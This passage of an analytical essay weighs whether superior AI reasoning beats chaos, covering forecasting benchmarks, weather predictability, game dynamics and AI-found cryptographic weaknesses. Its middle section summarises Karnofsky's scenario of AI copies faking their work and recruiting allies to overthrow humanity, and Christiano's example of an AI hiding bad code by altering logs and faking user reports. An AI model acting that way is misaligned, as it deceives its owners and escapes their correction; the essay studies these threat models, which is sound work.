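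Chaos gives some support to the prediction about persuasion. AI Impacts argues that wherever the brain behaves chaotically, even a near-perfect simulation of someone's brain would diverge from the original within about a second, so a manipulator couldn't reliably rehearse arguments on a copy. However, human swindlers deceive people without simulating them, and a better reasoner might have better rules of thumb about people in general.

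Narayanan and Kapoor restated the framework in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan still called it correct unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that discontinuity within two to ten years and expects it to make such claims about AI's limits moot. Self-improving AI could show that people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor believe, but if some of the error is irreducible, self-improvement will not remove it.

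Forecasting may settle part of this soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) puts the best systems level with the best people, though Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the systems may largely be copying market prices. Parity fits the prediction, but AI would also reach parity on the way to a large lead. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), therefore treats the next two years as the test. If AI levels off near parity, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. Daniel Reeves disagrees in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, because most events are about as chaotic as next month's weather, but wildly better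 at most other things. He thinks a low ceiling in forecasting proves as little about AI's other abilities as its inability to excel at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. Forecasting matters more than Candy Land for strategic competition, though, because plans depend on expectations about what will happen.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander also tries to estimate how much better than top forecasters an AI could be. He considers an event that a prediction market gives a 50% chance and that will in fact happen. If the best possible AI improved on top forecasters by as much as markets once improved on simple statistical models, it would give the event 54% on average. If people are as far from the limit in forecasting as he thinks they are in chess, it would give 62%. He calls this napkin maths, but the figures understate the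 AI's advantage. If its probabilities are accurate and it is equally confident on every question, it must pick the right side of these 50% questions 64% of the time to average 54% on what actually happens. To average 62%, it must be right about three times in four.

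## The case that reasoning wins through technology, speed and numbers

A government could still lose to an opponent with better weapons, quicker responses or far more workers, even if AI never becomes much better than people at forecasting wars and elections. People who hold the third view expect a superior reasoner to win in these ways. An army that can read its enemy's messages, for example, has less need to guess what the enemy will do. They accept much of what Barak and Edelman argue about long-range planning, but think most of the danger remains.

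### What limits the value of intelligence

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies an idea from economics to intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots don't help once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes thinking about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

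He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. He expects five things to hold it back. Some processes in the outside world can't be rushed, so an experiment on mice still has to wait for the animals' biology. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious people have produced many theories but lack the measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex to predict, and he thinks even a very powerful AI would see only marginally further ahead in a chaotic system than people and computers do today. Laws, habits and governments cause delays. AI also can't overcome physical limits such as the speed of light.

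Amodei agrees with Barak and Edelman about chaos but expects AI to transform medicine within a decade. His evidence is the history of biology, where he thinks that roughly one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. Hindsight makes this argument look a little stronger than it is, because nobody keeps a list of equally promising ideas that led nowhere.

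Amodei is writing about curing diseases, and his limits work differently in a contest. Economists have formulas for inputs that need each other, and a very simple one combines intelligence I with physical capacity P, such as factories and laboratories:

output = 1/(1/I + 1/P)

With intelligence and P both at 1, output is 0.5. Ten times the intelligence raises output to 0.91, and no amount of intelligence can raise it above 1 while P stays the same. But if two countries at war had equal factories and one had ten times the intelligence, the more intelligent country would produce nearly twice as much as the other. It could then use some of the surplus to build more factories, which would raise the limit. The numbers are invented, but they show how intelligence can give a large advantage over a rival even when its value has a low limit.

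Amodei expects something similar over longer periods, as intelligence gradually finds ways around the other limits. Clever physicists still need data, for example, but they can build a bigger particle accelerator sooner. A LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he still trusts the limits too much, because nobody can be confident that most of them can't be worked around. The objection is fair, but in a contest a workaround helps only if it comes before the opponent's next move. The limit that comes from people is also weaker than the others, because Amodei assumes an AI that doesn't want to break laws or harm anyone, and an attacker may have no such scruples.

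### Discoveries that don't depend on the opponent

A general who plans to outflank an enemy has to guess where the enemy will send reserves, and learns only in battle whether the guess was right. But an engineer can test a new engine on a stand first, and it will run the same way whatever the enemy is thinking.

Testing also makes long plans much more likely to succeed. A plan of ten steps, each 90% likely to work, usually fails if every step must work on the first attempt. If the planner can test each step and repeat the failures, the ten steps take about eleven attempts on average. A faster reasoner can make more attempts in the same time if the tests are quick. Software tests often take seconds, while aircraft tests take months, so this advantage should appear in software first. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to have some of its largest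 and earliest effects in cyber conflict for much the same reason.

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, suits this kind of work especially well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other attacks a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, in a new way. Neither affected any system in use.

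Even in mathematics, some discoveries are much easier to verify than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) how other people could check the two results. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and running it doesn't settle whether it is correct. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to check that the theorem describes the problem they care about.

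On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say that they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, which rest on different mathematics. The companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

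VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had told the government of similar but lesser progress. The discovery illustrates both parts of Amodei's argument. The weakness had always been there, so finding it did not require predicting anyone's behaviour, but turning it into a working attack would take resources as well as reasoning.

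A successful test also does not show how the opponent will respond. A drone may fly perfectly on the range and still fail at the front once the enemy starts jamming its signals. An inventor does not have to deal with an adapting opponent until someone uses the technology, which is an advantage because the inventor chooses when that happens.

### Many workers instead of one mastermind

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's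 working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent computers for more copies.

Amodei's assumptions lead to a similar figure. A few million copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, could do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people.

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that the copies want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. He compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who can attack only through the internet. He argues that the obvious defence, switching off the servers, might fail because the copies could fake the work their owners expected while recruiting human allies to buy property and rent servers elsewhere. He expects some warning signs, but notes that in civil wars people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together.

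The plan needs no brilliant strategy, but it relies heavily on the cooperation that Karnofsky assumes. If half the copies worked loyally for the defenders, they would largely cancel out the other half. Copies of one system may also share blind spots, so a hundred million of them could be easier to fool than a hundred million different people.

Karnofsky's AI reasons about as well as its opponents and wins because there are so many copies of it, so its win is not a victory for superior reasoning as defined here. It would be one only if better reasoning had produced the numbers, for example if one side began with as many computers as its rival and invested so well that it ended up with ten times as many. In Karnofsky's scenario, people build most of the computers and the AI uses them.

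In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a 2018 Japanese paper, Takahashi (2023) concludes that a system can't increase its advantage indefinitely by making more copies of itself. Copies in different places can't exchange information faster than light, and computers that share decisions over a network can't guarantee both agreement and a prompt response when connections fail. For most purposes this limit is far off. Light could travel halfway round the Earth in about 0.07 seconds, a delay that might matter when a missile is about to hit but would hardly matter in a campaign that lasts months.

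### Short tasks and long-range ends

In the discussion that followed Barak and Edelman's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that people could keep control by reserving long-range decisions for themselves. He agreed that AI's comparative advantage will probably be in short, well-defined work, and he shared their scepticism about an AI that outwits humanity at "3 dimensional chess". But he argued that an AI with ordinary long-range judgement could still use its exceptional short-range skills to pursue a distant goal.

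Christiano's example is an AI that writes software for a business. The owner trains it by running its code, monitoring the servers and reading what users say in the first hour. This rewards good code, but also code that hides trouble by altering logs or faking user reports. Weeks later the owner discovers some of the tampering and uses those cases to train the AI not to tamper. The AI may learn to stop tampering, or only to avoid tampering that the owner would eventually discover. In the second case it has acquired a long-term goal, although the owner only wanted working software. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

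A commenter objected that businesses would have to ignore a problem that was costing them money. To avoid alarming them, the AI would need to hide its tampering almost perfectly, which sounds very difficult even with superhuman skills. Christiano's story is speculative, and it mainly concerns how an AI might develop long-range goals. That question hardly arises in a war between two states, because the governments supply the goals.

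In any contest, a side that is much better at short tasks could follow a mediocre plan and still come out ahead. Barak and Edelman suggest that taking over the world might require setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without being detected. Listing those steps doesn't take superhuman foresight, and most of the work consists of shorter jobs such as writing software, persuading donors and designing experiments. The more skilled side would still need to notice when its plan was failing, but so would its opponent.

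Barak and Edelman answer that the opponent will also have AI for the short jobs. Barak expects hacking to remain a back-and-forth contest in which both sides use AI to look for unknown flaws, which attackers try to exploit and defenders try to fix. Christiano is less confident, because people would come to depend on AI to contain other AI, and the systems guarding them might join the attackers. They therefore disagree largely about whether each side can trust its own AI. Barak's answer seems right for two states that can trust their AI, as long as their systems are about equally good.

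### How long a lead lasts

A side with a technological lead has to use it before the opponent copies the technology, finds a defence or makes the same discovery. Software is particularly hard to keep exclusive. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials fear China could steal the AI companies' work on encryption. China may not need to steal it, since two companies found weaknesses independently and warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

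Defenders can also remove the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, having previously expected the move to take several years. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and described a "limited window" for strengthening defences. Whether such a window favours the attacker depends on the details. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, such as that an attacker needs only one success, and nine that it favours defenders, such as that they choose how to build the network. Lohn then considered how AI would affect each argument and found no single answer.

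The gap between AI developers gives some idea of how fast rivals catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long models that anyone can download take to match the best proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and notes that the gap resets with each round of releases.

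How much a lag of three or four months matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla estimates that the length of task proprietary models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a leader 4.4 months ahead can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If AI accelerated its own development until the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would give a ratio of 21. Both estimates of the lag compare released models, but the cryptographic weaknesses were found in tests of unreleased ones, so a company's real lead may be longer than the public estimates.

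Takahashi considers when a lead of this kind could become permanent. He defines a decisive advantage as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by the opponents, and argues that a slight edge in prediction or response time isn't enough. Many prediction problems become so much harder as they grow that extra computing power brings only a logarithmic gain. For example, if looking one step further ahead takes twice the computing power, a side with a thousand times as much as its rival can look about ten steps further. Ten extra steps would be a huge advantage in chess, but might be worth little in a war if each step covered only an hour. Takahashi's standard for dominance is also very high, since states have won many wars without an answer to everything the enemy might have done.

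He thinks dominance can also start with luck. One side may happen to gain a large lead in resources and use it to make further advances before the others catch up. The lead then becomes permanent, in what he calls a "frozen accident". The winner might reason no better than the losers, so its dominance wouldn't show that superior reasoning was the cause.

Takahashi assumes that technology spreads at a constant rate and that temporary imbalances of power fade, so his paper can't show that rivals will catch up in time. He describes two ways a leader could stay ahead. It could take control of most of the world's computing resources, which means overcoming its rivals while its lead is only temporary. Or it could keep redesigning its own hardware to grow exponentially more capable, but that requires physical experiments, which take time however clever the designer is.

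## How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted or steered

Proponents of all three views accept that chaos limits foresight, but they disagree about how much this matters. Mathematicians can calculate the limit for a simple system, and meteorologists have estimated it for the weather. Nobody has a comparable estimate for wars or markets, though researchers have found chaos in simulated players who learn from each other.

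### Why precision buys so little time

Suppose a forecaster knows the present state of a chaotic system with a small error ε. On average, the error grows by the same factor in each unit of time, so after a time t it is

error = ε × e^(λt)

The number λ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day. The forecast remains useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the error equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

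t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

The prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each extra day requires a larger increase in precision than the last. If errors double daily, instruments ten times as precise extend the horizon by 3.3 days, and instruments a hundred times as precise extend it by 6.6. Computing power helps in the same limited way. It reduces rounding errors and allows more detailed models, but it doesn't change how fast the system magnifies the remaining error.

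The formula also gives how much further ahead one side can predict than the other. If errors double daily, a side whose starting error is a thousand times smaller can predict about ten days further. Ten days is a large advantage over an opponent who can predict three days ahead, but a very small one over an opponent who can predict three hundred.

AI Impacts calculates how errors grow on an idealised pinball table. The table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. If two balls head for the centre of a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, the disk's curve makes them bounce off at an angle of 2d/R to each other, where R is the disk's radius. After crossing the 5 cm to the next disk, they are 2 × 5 × d/2, or 5d, apart. Hits away from the centre spread the paths even more, so the error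 grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

An error in the ball's position the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows by a factor of 5^12 in twelve bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. With a camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre, we can predict only about three bounces. Measuring a thousand times more finely adds about four bounces (ln 1000/ln 5 = 4.3), and another thousandfold improvement, down to the width of an atom, adds four more. Beyond that, quantum mechanics limits prediction, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

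AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence with better cameras might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but that no intelligence could predict it beyond twelve. The calculation supports this, but it doesn't show that other systems have the same limit, because λ differs enormously between systems such as a bouncing ball and the Earth's slowly churning mantle.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

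The formula assumes that large and small errors grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster, and they spread from small features such as storm clouds to larger weather patterns. Each halving of the measurement error therefore adds less time to the forecast than the one before. If the first halving adds a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter, and so on, the total gain can never exceed two days, however good the instruments become. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

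In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz estimate the limit by running a physics-based model from slightly different starting states. With today's starting errors, a perfect model would give useful forecasts of pressure, temperature and wind in the mid-latitudes for 8.5 days. Reducing those errors to a tenth would extend this to about 13 days, close to the two weeks that meteorologists have regarded as the limit since the 1960s. In these simulations, a further tenfold reduction would add almost nothing, rather than the four and a half days expected if each reduction added the same amount of time.

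Craig and Selz also show how much better reasoning has already improved forecasts. Between 2002 and 2018, forecasts from the European weather centre, ECMWF, gained 1.1 days of skill. When researchers applied one fixed forecasting system to each year's observations, the gain was only 0.3 days. New observations account for about a quarter of the improvement, and most of the rest came from better models and use of the data. Craig and Selz expect about four more days from better estimates of the starting state, largely by making fuller use of observations. That gain would be a reasoning advantage in the sense used here, though it needs a lot of computing power and is subject to the same limit on prediction.

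In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) seem to exceed that limit using GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. They made two forecasts for each day of 2020, 732 in all. They compared each with the 14 days of weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. At ten days, the adjustments reduced error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they used 32 days of weather instead. Those forecasts had detectable skill for 33 days and useful skill, by the usual standard, for 27.5 days.

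No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method requires data on the weather that followed. The corrections also differed from one date to the next. A forecaster could add the average correction to every starting state in advance, but that reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. The search also required extreme precision, because small errors in GraphCast double about once a day and so grow roughly a billionfold over 30 days. Ordinary computer arithmetic was too imprecise to fit more than about two weeks, so Vonich and Hakim used a more precise number format for the longer runs.

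They then gave the same starting states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its forecast error fell by at most 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62%. The comparison is a little unfair to Pangu-Weather because it can use only one of the two weather snapshots that GraphCast starts from. But a more accurate picture of the atmosphere should help any good model, so many of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own flaws.

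Later work by the same researchers strengthens this suspicion. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and used hindsight to adjust the model instead. A correction with only 0.25% as many adjustable numbers as GraphCast reduced the ten-day error by about as much as adjusting the starting state had. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's gain from the starting state alone then fell from 79% to 31%. They now say they can't separate real correction from overfitting, meaning adjustments that suit only one particular stretch of weather, and that this makes the 30-day result less certain evidence of a longer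 limit.

AI models may also be poor tools for measuring the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that small errors grow too slowly in these models because the training data leave out small features and quick changes. One version of Pangu-Weather forecasts in 24-hour steps and is useful for 9.3 days. In another version, which uses one-hour steps, small errors grow much faster, more like they do in physics-based models, but the forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

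Vonich and Hakim had suggested a different explanation, that small errors in the real atmosphere barely affect large weather patterns. In its favour, their forecasts followed real weather rather than a simulation. The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it was, at least for large patterns, but nobody has yet shown how to make useful forecasts beyond it.

The work of Hassanzadeh and colleagues also gives a reason to distrust confident claims that something can't be learned. They cite an older estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate was for a method that looked for a past day closely matching today, and close matches are extremely rare. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how one day's weather leads to the next, and they work better without some of the detail.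 People could easily have mistaken the older method's limit for a limit on all forecasting from past data.

### What remains predictable

Some knowledge of a chaotic system remains useful beyond the prediction horizon. A standard example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x). Errors double at each step on average, so someone who knows the first number to fifteen decimal places can't predict its value after about fifty steps. But over a long run, the number is below 0.1 about a fifth of the time and above 0.9 another fifth. Anyone who knows this could make money on bets about the millionth step against an opponent who thinks all values are equally likely.

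A better reasoner can still gain an advantage beyond the prediction horizon by knowing the system's statistics, but only until the opponent learns them too. The opponent is likely to know them already if many people have studied the system for a long time, and less likely to if the system involves a new kind of weapon or market.

Slow parts of a system can also stay predictable for longer than fast parts. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the weather, two weeks to two months ahead. Its forecasts were about as good overall as ECMWF's physics-based ones, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. Similarly, a general who can't predict next month's battles may still know how many shells each side's factories will produce.

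A model that makes good short forecasts can still make poor long ones. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight leading AI weather models for a simulated year each. Such models forecast well for up to 15 days, but failures in the longer runs included values that grew without limit and seasons that disappeared. An AI system that predicts an opponent's next move very well could likewise be poor at predicting the course of the whole contest.

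### Steering with small pushes

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that tiny, well-timed corrections can control a chaotic system. They used the fact that such a system typically contains many states or cycles that would repeat forever if undisturbed. For example, the rule 4x(1−x) turns 0.75 back into 0.75, but a number close to 0.75 moves away, roughly doubling its distance at each step.

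A controller waits until the number comes within 0.001 of 0.75 by itself, which takes about 700 steps on average. The next step would take the number up to about 0.002 from 0.75 on the other side, and an equal push in the opposite direction puts it back. With pushes ten times as large, the controller can start from ten times as far away and waits only about 70 steps. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method slightly changes a setting of the system instead of pushing the state directly, but the principle is the same.

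This controller never needs to forecast more than one step ahead. In general, a controller needs to predict only slightly further ahead than the time between its corrections. If errors double daily, they grow 128-fold between weekly corrections but only double between daily ones. The formula therefore shows how much less foresight a controller needs when it acts more often.

Chaos also magnifies deliberate pushes, so small ones can have large effects. NASA used this to redirect ISEE-3, a spacecraft launched in 1978 to study the solar wind. In 1982 its controllers began a series of small engine burns and close passes of the Moon that sent it towards a comet, using only the fuel it had left. In 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. The plan relied on forecasting as well as steering, but a spacecraft's motion is predictable for months, and no opponent was trying to push ISEE-3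 off course.

An opponent removes most of this saving in force, because chaos magnifies the opponent's pushes too. In the example of the number held at 0.75, an opponent who can push as hard as the controller can cancel every correction, and the natural doubling then carries the number away. To hold it there, the controller must be able to push harder than the opponent, whereas a push of 0.002 may be enough if the only disturbance is measurement error.

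*Two-Player Yorke's Game of Survival in Chaotic Transients* (Alfaro, Capeáns and Sanjuán, 2025) analyses a full contest of this kind. A number x is repeatedly replaced by 4.5x(1−x), a rule that on its own eventually carries almost every starting number out of the range from 0 to 1. At each step, both players also push the number by up to a fixed limit. The defender wins by keeping it in the range forever, and the attacker wins if it ever leaves. The paper calculates the starting numbers from which each player can win whatever the other does.

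In one example, the defender can push the number by up to 0.038 and the attacker by only 0.016, and the defender sees the attacker's push before responding. Even so, the defender can keep the number in range from only some starting points. From others the attacker can force a win, in one case within three steps, because the rule itself moves the number out of range. It takes 0.5 to 1.125, for instance. To be safe from every starting point, the defender would need a limit of 0.141, nearly nine times the attacker's, to bring the number back in range after both that jump and the attacker's push.

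It also matters whether one player sees the other's push before moving. If one does, then from every starting number one player or the other can force a win, but if they move at the same time, there can be starting numbers from which neither can.

Both players in this analysis calculate perfectly, so force, position and information decide the result. A better reasoner would gain only by exploiting an opponent's mistake or by reaching a winning position before the opponent recognised it. In a contest with thousands of variables, nobody could calculate the winning positions exactly, so mistakes would be common and better judgement would matter more.

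### Whether competition itself is chaotic

These results apply to war and business only as far as such contests are chaotic. Noise also produces irregular histories, so an irregular history isn't enough to show chaos. The direct test would be to compare two runs that began almost identically and see how fast they diverged. Meteorologists can do this in a simulation, but historians can't do it with real wars or companies.

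Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, looked for chaos in simulated players instead. Two players repeatedly play a game in which each has 50 possible moves. The researchers draw the payoffs at random once and then keep them fixed. Each player gives every move a score Q and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). After each round of learning, the score changes:

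new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current mix of moves

The number β measures how strongly a player favours the moves with the best scores, and α measures how quickly the player forgets. The learning is deterministic, so any irregularity comes from the players reacting to each other.

The players settled into fixed habits when they forgot quickly and one player's gain was close to the other's loss. When they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, their play often cycled or became chaotic. The chaos was most complicated with long memories and moderately opposed interests. A player might hardly use a move for a long time and then suddenly favour it. Total payoffs also alternated between quiet and turbulent periods, much as prices do in financial markets.

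*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the model beyond two players. In two-player zero-sum games, it found chaos only in the limit where players forget nothing. With three or more players, chaos appeared in zero-sum games even when players did forget. When players' payoffs are uncorrelated, the rate of forgetting needed for stability, relative to β, rises with the square root of the number of opponents, so at the same β, ten players must forget three times as fast as two.

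If the model is a fair guide, a contest between two sides with directly opposed interests is the least likely kind to be chaotic. A market with many firms, or diplomacy among several powers that share some interests, is more likely to be chaotic. This somewhat weakens the argument that chaos makes a two-sided war unpredictable, though real wars also involve allies, neutrals and rivals within each government.

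The model's payoffs are random and fixed, unlike real payoffs, which change with technology and alliances. Its players follow one family of learning rules and never look ahead or reason about their opponents' thinking. The simulations with five players allowed only four moves each, so the conclusions about large games with many players rest on approximate mathematics. Galla and Farmer compared the model's settings with experiments on people and concluded that real learning may happen in or near the chaotic range when interests are not strictly opposed. But those experiments offered only a few moves, and the fitted values varied considerably from game to game.

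Chaos can also create opportunities for a better reasoner. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found chaos even in games where each player has only two moves. One such game is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who adapt too quickly fall into a nearly regular cycle of reacting to each other. A player who noticed the pattern could predict the opponent's moves and win more often. Pangallo and colleagues point out that this might not end the cycle, because forecasting takes effort and several forecasters reacting to each other can produce complicated behaviour again. They also think real players would probably change how they learn during the game.

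Galla and Farmer conjecture that no learning method could predict play from past data in the more complicated kind of chaos, because the players would almost never return to a similar enough situation. Much the same reasoning produced the estimate of 10^30 years for the weather. Their argument may be right for games, but it needs testing against modern methods.

Even if the two studies of random games are right, a player doesn't need to predict the thousandth round to profit from the next one. In the model, each player's mix of moves changes slowly and follows a fixed rule. An opponent who worked out that rule could make a small gain each round by choosing the best reply to the current mix. The simulations don't show how much such an opponent would win, because every player in them learns by the same rule.

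## How well wars and politics can be forecast from scarce data

Since the 1980s, psychologists have asked people to forecast real wars and elections and counted how often they were right. The results give a rough idea of how much further ahead a better reasoner can predict. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can rerun a war to measure how fast two nearly identical versions diverge.

Forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion an 80% chance. If it happens, the error is 0.2 and the score is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. If it doesn't, the error is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

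If an event has a 70% chance of happening and nobody could know more than that, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average. One who says 90% will average 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%, so overconfidence can cancel out everything a forecaster knows. Because nobody can average less than 0.21 on such events, a mediocre score alone doesn't show whether the forecaster was mediocre or the events were hard to predict.

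### Experts, superforecasters and time

Philip Tetlock started collecting predictions from political experts because respected analysts disagreed so deeply about where the Cold War was heading. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported that the experts were barely more accurate than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Ten years later, in *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner described a small group of people who did much better.

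Accuracy also fell for more distant events, and the experts' predictions declined towards chance about five years out. In Tetlock's later tournaments, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This large gain in range came mostly from better use of public information, but it was a gain of months and is little evidence about plans that take decades.

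Forecast accuracy falls faster with time on some subjects than on others. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. A likely reason is that a bomb programme takes years of visible work, while a border can move within weeks of a government's collapse.

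### Where AI forecasters stand

Language models from 2023 often forecast about as well as chance, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall a podcast in which Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two years, and was much closer.

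In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer tell several AI systems apart from superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark, ForecastBench. Half the questions (dataset questions) come from regularly updated statistics such as share prices and conflict deaths, and the rest (market questions) come from prediction platforms. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is 14 to 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

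ForecastBench turns Brier scores into an index by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. Always saying 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for ordinary language models. He notes that ordinary people and models are much closer to chance than to perfection, but the square root makes them look worse than they are. A forecaster who was 83% confident on every question and right 83% of the time would score about 62. One who was 89% confident and right 89% of the time would score about 69. These percentages are only a guide, because the organisers adjust for difficulty and many questions are easy.

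Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their answers, although controlled trials show that teams do better. Since then, AI systems have answered different questions, so the comparison relies on estimates of how hard each set was. Good Judgment also doubts that some questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, require much judgement. Its criticisms of the design are sound, although it has a commercial interest in the result.

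Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human scores by matching ten professionals against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, each season. Its scoring is logarithmic. A lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these figures:

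| Season | Professionals' average lead (points per question) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The summer lead has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart by luck. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, far more than the team of the ten best bots, so having many mediocre forecasters did not make up for a lack of skill.

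Metaculus also holds a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won it for the first time. But each Cup has only about fifty questions, and the spring Cup had 1,130 human entrants, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. With so many entrants and so few questions, winning takes luck as well as skill, so the professionals' results are better evidence of parity.

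### Beating the market price

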